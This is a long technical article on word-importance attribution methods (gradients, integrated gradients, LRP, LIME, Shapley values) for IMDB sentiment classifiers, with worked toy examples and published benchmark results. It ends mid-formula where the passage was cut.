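# Word importance scores for sentiment classifiers on IMDB reviews, and whether they show what the model used

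## What does it mean to explain a review's label by its words?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion in a piece of writing, usually as "positive" or "negative". Film reviews have been the standard test material for two decades. The classifier gives no reasons for its label, and attribution methods are meant to supply them. An attribution method takes one review and one classifier and computes a number, the importance score, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit. Software can then colour the review by score, so a negative review might show "waste" in dark red, "boring" in a slightly paler red and the rest in grey.

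With one simple sort of classifier, the coloured words in such a picture are exactly why the model called the review negative. It is natural to read the picture the same way for the classifiers people now use, but that reading can be badly wrong, even when the coloured words look like a perfect explanation.

### The IMDB reviews

Much of the evidence comes from 50,000 Internet Movie Database (IMDB) reviews that Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected for *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. Each reviewer had rated the film from one to ten stars. The team labelled reviews with four or fewer stars negative and those with seven or more positive, and left out the rest. Half the reviews are for training and half for testing. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

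The team also accepted no more than 30 reviews of any one film, and no film appears in both halves. They took these precautions because of a problem the team found in Bo Pang and Lillian Lee's older collection of 2,000 film reviews, where 1,299 reviews shared a film with at least one other. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had only positive or only negative reviews. In the usual splits of that collection, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could therefore do well by memorising the names of characters. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is meant to test, is called a shortcut. Separating the films removes this shortcut but leaves others, such as the numeric ratings that some reviewers type into their text.

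According to the readme file, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the download contains 50,000 unlabelled reviews besides the labelled ones, and a list with an expected star rating for every word in the vocabulary. The rating is a rough guide to how favourable the word is on average.

IMDB reviews are long by the standards of the field. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 292 tokens and a maximum of 3,045. The average is only 179 in the version prepared for *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), so figures from different papers do not always describe quite the same data. The opinion is also not always clear from the opening lines. In *Analysis of the Evolution of Advanced Transformer-Based Language Models* (2023), a classifier that read at most 64 tokens of each review had an F1 score 8.3 points lower than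 one that read up to 384. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

### The classifiers

The oldest approach still in use is the bag of words. The program counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in the review and ignores word order, so "not good, just long" and "not long, just good" become the same input. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in the review. Maas and colleagues classified 87.80% or 88.23% of the test reviews correctly this way, depending on how they scaled the counts.

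A recurrent network preserves word order. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token inside the model, then processes the vectors one at a time, updating a running state. The state at "good" can therefore differ depending on whether "not" came before it. The usual type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Jain and Wallace ran over each review in both directions. Their LSTM's F1 on IMDB was 0.88, about the same as the 2011 score for word counts, though the two scores use different measures and test reviews.

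BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder: a stack of layers, twelve in the basic version, each of which recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the others. It learns first from plain text, by guessing hidden words, and then from labelled reviews. A special marker precedes the review, and a small linear classifier turns the marker's final vector into a probability. The error rate on the test reviews was 11.07% when Sun and colleagues took the label from the first layer and 5.42% when they took it from the last. Mixing the tokens thus halves the errors, but it also makes the contribution of any single word hard to isolate.

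BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and 12.69% of IMDB reviews are longer, so part of each longer review is cut before the model runs. Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the beginning, only the end, and a piece of each. Error rates ranged from 5.42% to 5.63%, so the choice hardly affects accuracy. It does affect which words can explain the label, because a word that was cut cannot have influenced it.

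A prompted language model needs no training on reviews. Someone writes an instruction and adds the review, and the model writes the label. The prompt in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instructs the model to answer with exactly one word, POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, and to ignore any instructions inside the review. The paper's sample review, of the film *Volcano*, contains the positive words "good" and "preferred" but is labelled negative. The reviewer preferred a different volcano film and writes that the makers of this one "have lost sight of the cornerstone of a good story".

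*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared encoders and prompted models on 12,500 IMDB test reviews. BERT reached 93.43% accuracy, and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same family, reached 94.84%. GPT-4o reached 96.11% with only an instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 96.48% with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Training on the task still helps the smaller models. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classifiers that get no labelled examples, several compact encoders adapted on other data had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91 on IMDB, while an encoder with only general training scored 0.51, no better than chance.

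Using a commercial large language model to gain the last few points of accuracy usually means losing access to the logits that many attribution methods need. A logit is the model's raw score for a class before it becomes a probability. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a fine-tuned encoder exposes its logits, whereas the commercial services behind large language models typically return only the finished answer or a rough approximation of a probability.

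### Where word scores are exact

Take a linear bag-of-words classifier that has learned these weights: +2.0 for "wonderful", −1.5 for "dull" and −0.2 for "plot", with a constant of +0.1 that it adds to every review. A review contains each of the three words once and nothing else that the model knows. Its logit for "positive" is

2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4

and the standard conversion gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The label is positive, by a small margin.

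Here the question "how much did each word matter?" has a complete answer. "Dull" contributed −1.5, so deleting it raises the logit by 1.5 whatever else the review contains. The three contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the logit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several well-known methods for computing these scores all return the weight times the input for a linear model, even though some use the model's derivatives and another removes inputs one at a time.

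This exactness holds for the logit but not for the probability. Deleting "dull" from this review raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.87, a gain of 0.27. If "wonderful" were missing, the same deletion would raise it from 0.17 to 0.48, a gain of 0.31. The logit changes by the same amount in both cases, but its conversion to a probability is nonlinear.

### A toy model with two words for the same praise

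Once the logit is no longer a plain sum, the model's parameters stop doubling as importance scores, as the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) notes. A very small example is enough to show the trouble. Let x1 be 1 if the word "excellent" is in the review and 0 if not, let x2 do the same for "superb", and let the model's score for "positive" be

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

One word of praise is enough, and a second adds nothing.

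| "excellent" (x1) | "superb" (x2) | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a review contains both words, and we want to know how much "excellent" mattered. Deleting it leaves f at 1, so by that measure it did not matter at all. Adding it to a review with neither word raises f from 0 to 1, so by that measure it accounts for the whole change. A third measure gives each word half the credit, because the two play identical roles in f. All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. In the linear model, those questions have the same answer, so there is no need to choose between them.

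No scoring formula can avoid this problem. If each word's score must equal the drop in f when that word alone is removed, both scores are 0. If the two scores must also add up to the drop when both words are removed, they must sum to 1, which contradicts the first requirement. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* calls these requirements Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2, and makes the general point that they can't both hold when the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects, because each input gets only one number.

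Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this shape to criticise the methods of their day. They called the effect saturation, meaning that the first input has already pushed the output as far as it will go. They had images and DNA sequences in mind, but film reviews could produce it too, because someone who loves a film usually says so more than once in 300 tokens.

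Attribution methods also disagree on real classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applies four common methods to one BERT model and one sentence from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review snippets, and the four colourings of the sentence differ. One sentence is little evidence of how often this happens, but a user who saw only one colouring would have no hint that other methods gave different ones.

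### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had for years confused two qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. It can have either quality without the other, so they consider it a mistake to prefer one set of scores over another because it looks right.

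One of the reviews that Jain and Wallace print is negative and contains the phrase "what a waste of time". A highlight on "waste" would satisfy anybody. But a program could produce that highlight from the word list that comes with the dataset, by colouring whichever words have the lowest expected rating. It would never consult the classifier. It would colour the review in the same way for BERT, for an LSTM and for a broken model that calls every review negative. That is a plausible highlight with no claim to be faithful, and nothing in the picture gives it away. (Jain and Wallace took theirs from the model's own attention weights, the shares in which it averages its token vectors, and whether that is any better became a long dispute.)

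An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In the linear example, the −0.2 for "plot" is perfectly faithful, but few readers would find it convincing, because "plot" isn't a negative word. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, trained a program to pick ten words from each IMDB review to explain a classifier's label. They accept that people may dislike the words a model relies on, writing that "we are explaining the given model, not human". Yet they also commend their highlights for readable phrases such as "fabulous dancer" and for catching "Oscar", which only implies praise, and these merits concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

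The same paper shows how hard it is to measure faithfulness by asking people. Twenty employees of the technology company Tencent saw only the ten chosen words from each of 500 reviews and guessed the sentiment, and their guesses matched the classifier's label 92.98% of the time. But the classifier was right on 88.60% of test reviews, so if someone who had never seen it picked ten words that gave away each review's true sentiment, the guesses would still match its labels nearly nine times in ten.

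Jacovi and Goldberg would leave human judgement out of evaluating whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot judge this, they argue, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Measuring how much an explanation helps its users does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels that come with coloured punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations would not show how the model chose its labels.

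Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any highlight can be completely faithful. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks will find inputs on which the explanation is wrong. Highlights also rest on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The linear classifier meets this assumption, but the toy model does not. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. One of their examples is a method that fails on question answering but does well enough on the sentiment of film reviews.

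Later work has largely adopted this view. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts it outright and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. Researchers still have no agreed scale for faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. These tests can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three criteria and shows that no two always rank explanations in the same order, so the attribution method that ranks first under one criterion may not rank first under another.

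## How do gradient methods score each word?

In a linear classifier, a word's weight is the rate at which the logit changes as the word's count rises. A neural network has no fixed weight for a word, but standard software can quickly compute rates of change for any one review. Gradient methods turn these rates into importance scores. They need the model's internal parameters, so they work on BERT or Meta's openly released Llama models, but not on most commercial models.

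### From a gradient to one number per token

Gradient methods compute the gradient of the logit with respect to each token's embedding, because the embedding consists of numbers that can be varied slightly, unlike the word itself. In the basic version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so its gradient does too. Each number in the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when the corresponding number in the embedding changes very slightly and the rest of the review stays the same. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all tokens. These gradients cover every route by which a token affects the label, including its effect on its neighbours' vectors and, in a model with attention, on the attention weights.

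Nobody can colour a word with 768 numbers, so the method has to reduce them to one. Take the token "dull", and suppose that its embedding has only two numbers, (2, 1), and that the gradient of the logit for "positive" is (−0.6, 0.8). Four reductions are common:

| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−0.6 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.1 |
| L1 norm | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| L2 norm | √(0.36 + 0.64) | 1.0 |
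| Dot product with the embedding | 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 | −0.4 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which a small shift of the token's embedding could change the logit. The L1 norm is the same rate when the size of a shift is measured by its largest change in any coordinate. Neither norm can be negative, so they show how sensitive the model is to a token, but not whether the token counts for or against the label. In a mixed review, "boring" and "wonderful" may both get high scores.

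The dot product, which researchers call gradient × input, is the rate at which the logit changes as the embedding grows longer without changing direction. In the example, making the vector for "dull" 1% longer lowers the logit for "positive" by about 0.004, so the score is negative and the token counts against that label. Shrinking the vector to zero would raise the logit by 0.4 if the slope stayed the same, as it does in a linear classifier. In a network, the slope can change, so the 0.4 is only an extrapolation.

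The mean also has a sign, but it is nearly useless because it shows what would happen if every number in the embedding increased by the same amount, and no property of a word corresponds to that shift. In the example, the mean has the opposite sign to gradient × input.

The method used to reduce a word's gradient vector to a single score can by itself reverse an explanation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives an example sentence from SST-2 in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest importance score from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient × input, though both use the same kind of gradient. The scores can differ because a long gradient at right angles to the word's embedding has a large L2 norm, but its dot product with the embedding, which is the gradient × input score, is zero. Which score finds planted words more reliably depends on the model.

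### When the gradient is zero

In the toy model f = min(1, x1 + x2), x1 is 1 if a review contains "excellent" and x2 is 1 if it contains "superb". A review with both words has x1 + x2 = 2. The function is flat once the sum exceeds 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is any score computed from them. A highlight based on these scores would mark neither word, even though the two words produce the whole output.

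Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this objection with a function of one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. They proposed a minimum requirement that gradients fail. If an input differs from the reference input in only one feature and the model's output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score.

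*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the limitation more generally. A gradient explains the derivative of the logit, not the logit itself, so it picks out tokens for which a slight change would matter. Someone who asks why a review got its label usually wants to know instead what the tokens contributed as they stand.

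### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is to measure the slope along a whole line that leads to the review, instead of only at its end. The line starts at a reference input x′, which stands for an empty review, and ends at the actual input x. The point a fraction α of the way along is x′ + α(x − x′). If F is the model's output, the score of the i-th number in the input is

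IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The method scores each number in a token's embedding by multiplying how far the number moves by the average slope along the way. The token's importance score is the sum of these scores.

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the reference input and the review. The name for this property is completeness, and the proof is short. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point of the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

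g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of the scores.

In the toy model, the reference input is a review with neither word, (0, 0). On the path from there to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. The function rises with a slope of 1 in each input until α = 0.5 and is flat after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each word gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

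The proof needs a gradient to exist along nearly all of the line. The toy function has a corner at α = 0.5, but a single point does not affect an integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that networks that use ReLU or take the larger of two values do not always meet this condition. For example, max(x1, x2) gives the same outputs as the toy model for all four combinations of the two words, but it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the line runs along the function's crease. Software still returns numbers because it uses a convention to choose a gradient at such points.

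Computers replace the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ, summed over the points α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1

With five steps in the toy model, the slope is 1 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 and 0 at the other three points, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 21 steps, the total is 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the two differ.

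That comparison can detect a bad approximation but not a bad explanation, because a method that gave the entire change in output to the first word of every review would also satisfy completeness. A different path through the toy model would satisfy it too. If "excellent" goes from 0 to 1 before "superb" does, "excellent" gets 1 and "superb" gets 0, because the function is already at its maximum when "superb" starts to change. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with a theorem that, among methods that integrate along a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles and equal values. Later variants move the starting point or bend the path, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) they all satisfy completeness, so the property can't help in choosing between them.

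### What counts as an empty review

For a photograph, a common reference input is a black image, which a model could actually receive, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced every embedding with zeros. They conceded that this is not a valid text input, but argued that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Others use the embedding of an existing token: the padding token that fills short texts up to a common length, the unknown-word token, or [MASK], which BERT uses in place of a hidden word.

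The choice of reference input changes what the scores explain. Scores computed against a row of [MASK] tokens explain why the model's output for the review differs from its output for that row, which may already favour one label. If the logit is −2 for the reference input and 3 for the review, the word scores must add up to 5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input whose output is near zero. For a two-class sentiment model, this makes sense only for the logit, since a probability of zero for "positive" would be a confident prediction of "negative".

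The choice of reference input also affects whether the extra computation in integrated gradients improves the scores. In the planted-word tests on BERT in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, integrated gradients with a zero reference input did no better than gradient × input, even with 1,000 steps. Using [MASK] as the reference input mostly improved the results.

### Points between two embeddings

A model's vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are isolated points. The vector halfway between those for [MASK] and "dull", for example, doesn't represent any word, and the model never receives it in training or use. Yet integrated gradients computes nearly all its slopes at such points, with every token in the review partway between [MASK] and its own embedding.

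This is more than a technicality, because the values at these points affect the scores. Change the toy model to

f = min(1, x1 + x2²)

Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so this model gives the same output as the original for every possible review. It does change the values in between, so along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the function now reaches its maximum at α = 0.618. Integrated gradients then give 0.618 to "excellent" and 0.382 to "superb" instead of 0.5 each. The method can therefore give different scores for two classifiers that have the same output for every review. The plain gradient has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it measures the effect of a tiny shift in a word's embedding, and the shifted embedding no longer matches any word.

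### Logits, probabilities and pieces of words

A user has to choose whether to explain the logit or the probability. For a classifier with one logit, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, but it is the same for every token, so the ranking by gradient norm or gradient × input doesn't change. With integrated gradients, the factor varies along the line from the baseline to the input. Explaining the probability gives more weight to points where p is near 0.5, which can change the ranking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* compared the two choices and found a difference only for integrated gradients.

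A prompted language model has a logit for every token it might write. The logit for "Positive" may be high partly because the instructions ask for either "Positive" or "Negative", which raises the logit for "Negative" as well. Scoring each word by its contribution to the difference between the two logits cancels this shared effect. Arras and colleagues do the equivalent in a grammar test, using the difference between the logits for a singular and a plural verb.

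BERT and most language models split rare words into pieces, so the pieces' scores must be combined to give readers one colour per word. Signed scores from gradient × input or integrated gradients can be added, and adding them preserves completeness. Arras and colleagues note that L1 norms and squared L2 norms can be added too. This doesn't work for ordinary L2 norms. If the gradients of two pieces have norms of 3 and 4, the norm for the whole word is 5, not 7. Adding also tends to favour words with many pieces, so a rare name may get a darker colour than "bad" just because it was split into more pieces.

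### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the tokens, working backward from the output one layer at a time. Wherever the network adds up several values, LRP splits the amount assigned to the sum among those values, in proportion to what each one added.

In the linear classifier of the previous section, "wonderful" added 2.0, "dull" −1.5, "plot" −0.2 and the constant 0.1, for a logit of 0.4. The rule gives "wonderful" 2.0/0.4 of the logit, which is 2.0, and it returns the exact contributions of the other terms in the same way. Deeper in a network, the amount that arrives at a sum may differ from the sum itself. If 1.0 arrived here, the shares would be 5.0, −3.75, −0.5 and 0.25. They still add up to 1.0, but each is large because the divisor, 0.4, is small. A sum closer to zero would make them even larger, so practical versions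 of the rule add a small number, ε, to the divisor.

When a step has one input and one output, as ReLU does, LRP passes the amount through unchanged. The amounts in each layer therefore add up to the logit, except for what the constants absorb. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) was an early paper that applied LRP to text classifiers. Where the paper's network kept only the largest of several values, LRP gave that value the whole amount.

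Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT to address saturation. It compares the model's output with its output on a reference input and divides the difference among the words. In the toy model, x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so each unit of the sum adds half a unit of output, and each word gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, but DeepLIFT needs one backward pass instead of many.

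The drawback of this saving is that the scores can depend on how a programmer writes the function. A programmer can write the toy function as a single step, min(1, s), where s = x1 + x2. LRP then passes 1 back to s and gives each word 0.5. The programmer can also write 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which returns the same output for every value of s. For this review, ReLU(1 − s) is 0 and the constant 1 supplies the entire output, so LRP gives everything to the constant and nothing to either word. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that scores should never depend on such details. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, but LRP and DeepLIFT do not, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of larger differences.

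### Relevance propagation in transformers

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which contain operations that the original LRP rules did not cover. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by token vectors, and both depend on the review. The softmax function produces these weights by turning raw scores into shares that sum to 1. Other layers rescale each vector to a standard size.

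*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derived a rule for each of these operations. A product sends half of its amount to each factor. Softmax uses gradient × input, which loses some of the amount because softmax returns equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, and so behaves partly like a constant. Rescaling passes the amount through as if the divisor were fixed. Gradient × input would lose almost the whole amount here, because it measures the effect of making a vector longer, and rescaling cancels that effect by restoring every vector to a standard size. An earlier version, CP-LRP, also fixes the divisor but treats the attention weights as constants, so the whole amount travels through the token vectors.

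Arras and colleagues found a simple way to compute AttnLRP. They replace each product with the sum of two halves, one of which the software treats as a constant. This halves the gradient without changing the output. With a few such changes, ordinary gradient × input returns the AttnLRP scores. On BERT, their program ran nearly twice as fast as the specialised library.

On IMDB, the transformer versions of LRP do much better than plain gradients, at least by deletion tests. Achtibat and colleagues explained the labels that LLaMa 2-7b assigned. They replaced tokens from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient × input 0.12 and random scores −0.01.

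*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with BERT on IMDB, run by researchers who developed neither version of LRP. CP-LRP scored slightly higher than AttnLRP, at 6.75 against 6.36 on the paper's scale. Integrated gradients scored −0.72, meaning that removing the tokens it ranked least important did more damage than removing those it ranked most important. Both LRP versions did better than gradients in both studies, but the studies differ on which version did best.

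You et al. nonetheless criticize LRP. They show that the halving rule's scores depend on how the program groups a multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. They also compare each method's scores with the drop in the logit when one token at a time is missing. On IMDB, the correlation was only 0.26 for CP-LRP, 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.00 for integrated gradients.

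Those correlations are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. Ranking tokens by the effect of removing each one alone scored 3.14 in the same deletion test, less than half the score of either version of LRP. This may be because reviews repeat their praise. As in the toy model, removing one word at a time then gives near-zero scores, which a good attribution method should not reproduce.

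Newer work extends the rules. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions leave out the part of the input that encodes each token's position, so they lose some of the amount they are supposed to conserve. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for the basic operations that software records as it runs a network, so the rules carry over to new network designs.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) send the answer token's vector backwards through the network, using AttnLRP's treatment of softmax. They tested the method on IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B by blanking the top-ranked tokens and measuring how probable the correct label remained. Lower scores are better. Their method scored 69.34, compared with 81.29 for integrated gradients and 82.65 for gradient × input. The plain gradient scored 84.52, no better than ranking tokens at random (84.44). They did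 not include AttnLRP in the comparison.

### Running time

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed eight methods on IMDB reviews, using two language models on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The table gives the average time per review in seconds.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
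| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM (gradients combined with attention) | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent (repeatedly replaces words) | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing (blanks token vectors) | 45.20 | 47.80 |

By these figures, scoring the 25,000 IMDB test reviews with the Llama model would take about 4 hours for gradient × input, 45 hours for integrated gradients and 13 days for Value Zeroing. Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, needs gradients yet took half as long as the gradient alone, so the software must account for part of the gap. They ran the competing methods through a general-purpose library.

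Integrated gradients took about ten times as long as gradient × input, even with only 16 steps. Huang and Chan chose that number partly to save memory, and it is below the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, 300 steps would take about two minutes per review. AttnLRP is not in the table, but it needs only one backward pass, so its running time should be closer to that of gradient × input.

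Integrated gradients took longer than gradient × input but did not reliably produce better scores. Huang and Chan also blanked tokens at random, with probabilities that depended on their importance scores, and measured how much the model's output changed, once keeping the important tokens and once removing them. On IMDB, integrated gradients did slightly better than gradient × input on both measures with Llama, but worse on both with Mistral.

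## How do methods that remove words score them?

Removing a word and running the classifier again is a more direct way to find out what the word contributes to a label. Methods that do this need only the classifier's output, not its gradients or parameters, so they also work on a commercial model if the service returns probabilities. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explained GPT-4o mini's answer to a true-or-false question by masking words of the question and recording how the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. The methods differ mainly in which words they remove together and what, if anything, they put in the gaps.

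### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes a single token. If f(x) is the output for the whole review and f(x₋ᵢ) is the output without token i, the importance score is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

A positive score means that the token raised the output. A review of 292 tokens, the IMDB average, takes 293 runs of the model.

In the toy model, leave-one-out gives 0 to both "excellent" and "superb", because either word makes up for the loss of the other.

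Real classifiers seem to have a similar problem with long texts. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single tokens from the inputs of BERT classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. On the film-review sentences of SST, which average about 20 tokens, accuracy fell by 3.52 percentage points. On MultiRC, a question-answering dataset whose inputs average 299 tokens, about as long as an IMDB review, it fell by only 1.10 points. Deleting a token can change the output without changing the label, so the scores need not be zero, but in a long text most of them are differences between two nearly equal numbers.

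### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard program does with a text of d distinct words:

1. It draws a number s between 1 and d, all equally likely, and deletes s distinct words at random. If the review contains "good" ten times and the draw includes "good", all ten go.
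2. It runs the classifier on what remains and records the probability y of the label. It repeats these two steps 5,000 times by default.
3. It gives each shortened review a weight π, which is smaller the more words are missing.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts y from a list z of ones and zeros, which marks the words still present. The coefficients of this linear model are the importance scores.

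The weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The number ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A review that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The program then looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where the sum runs over the shortened reviews and β includes a constant. The last term discourages large coefficients. At its default strength, λ = 1, it makes little difference when the samples far outnumber the distinct words.

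The toy model has only four possible inputs, so one can do the fit by hand, weighting all four equally. The model outputs 0 when neither word is present and 1 in the other three cases. Its output averages 1 when "excellent" is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so the coefficient of "excellent" is 0.5, and by symmetry so is that of "superb". The constant is 0.25. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, where the true outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25, but the two scores of 0.5 don't show this error.

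### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME's scores vary from run to run because the deletions are random. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough samples they settle on fixed values, which depend on the classifier, the review and the settings. With a wide bandwidth and many distinct words, the value for word j is, up to a constant factor, approximately

(average output when word j is present) − (the same average for a typical other word)

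They checked the result on classifiers simple enough that the correct scores are known. If a classifier only tests whether one word is present, that word scores 1 and all others score 0. They also tested a linear classifier that uses TF-IDF values, which are word counts scaled up for rare words and then normalised so that each text's vector has length 1. Each word's score is then about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting some words raises the normalised values of the rest, but it is the same for every word, so the ranking is correct.

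The formulas also cover the toy model, because min(1, z₁ + z₂) equals z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ when both are 0 or 1. Suppose a long review contains "excellent" and "superb" and the classifier ignores every other word. If all samples count equally, each of the two words gets about 0.5. The default bandwidth gives more weight to samples with few words removed, which usually still contain the other word, so the scores drop to about 0.37. As the bandwidth shrinks, they approach 0, the leave-one-out score. The bandwidth therefore determines how much of the review is missing when LIME measures a word's effect, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one Yelp review, the score of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

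It is also unclear how many samples LIME needs. The number proven to guarantee convergence grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which makes it impractical for a full-length review, though LIME may converge with far fewer in practice. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested this on IMDB and found that with fewer than about 4,000 samples, slightly changing the number of samples produced very different explanations. The default of 5,000 is not far above that. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's lasting popularity, despite its instability, to its working with any model and being faster than computing exact Shapley values. Running LIME at least twice on the same review and comparing the highlights is a sensible minimum check.

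### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to classifiers, with the words as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Let f(S) be the output when only the words in the set S remain. For a review of n words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / (n × C(n−1, |S|))

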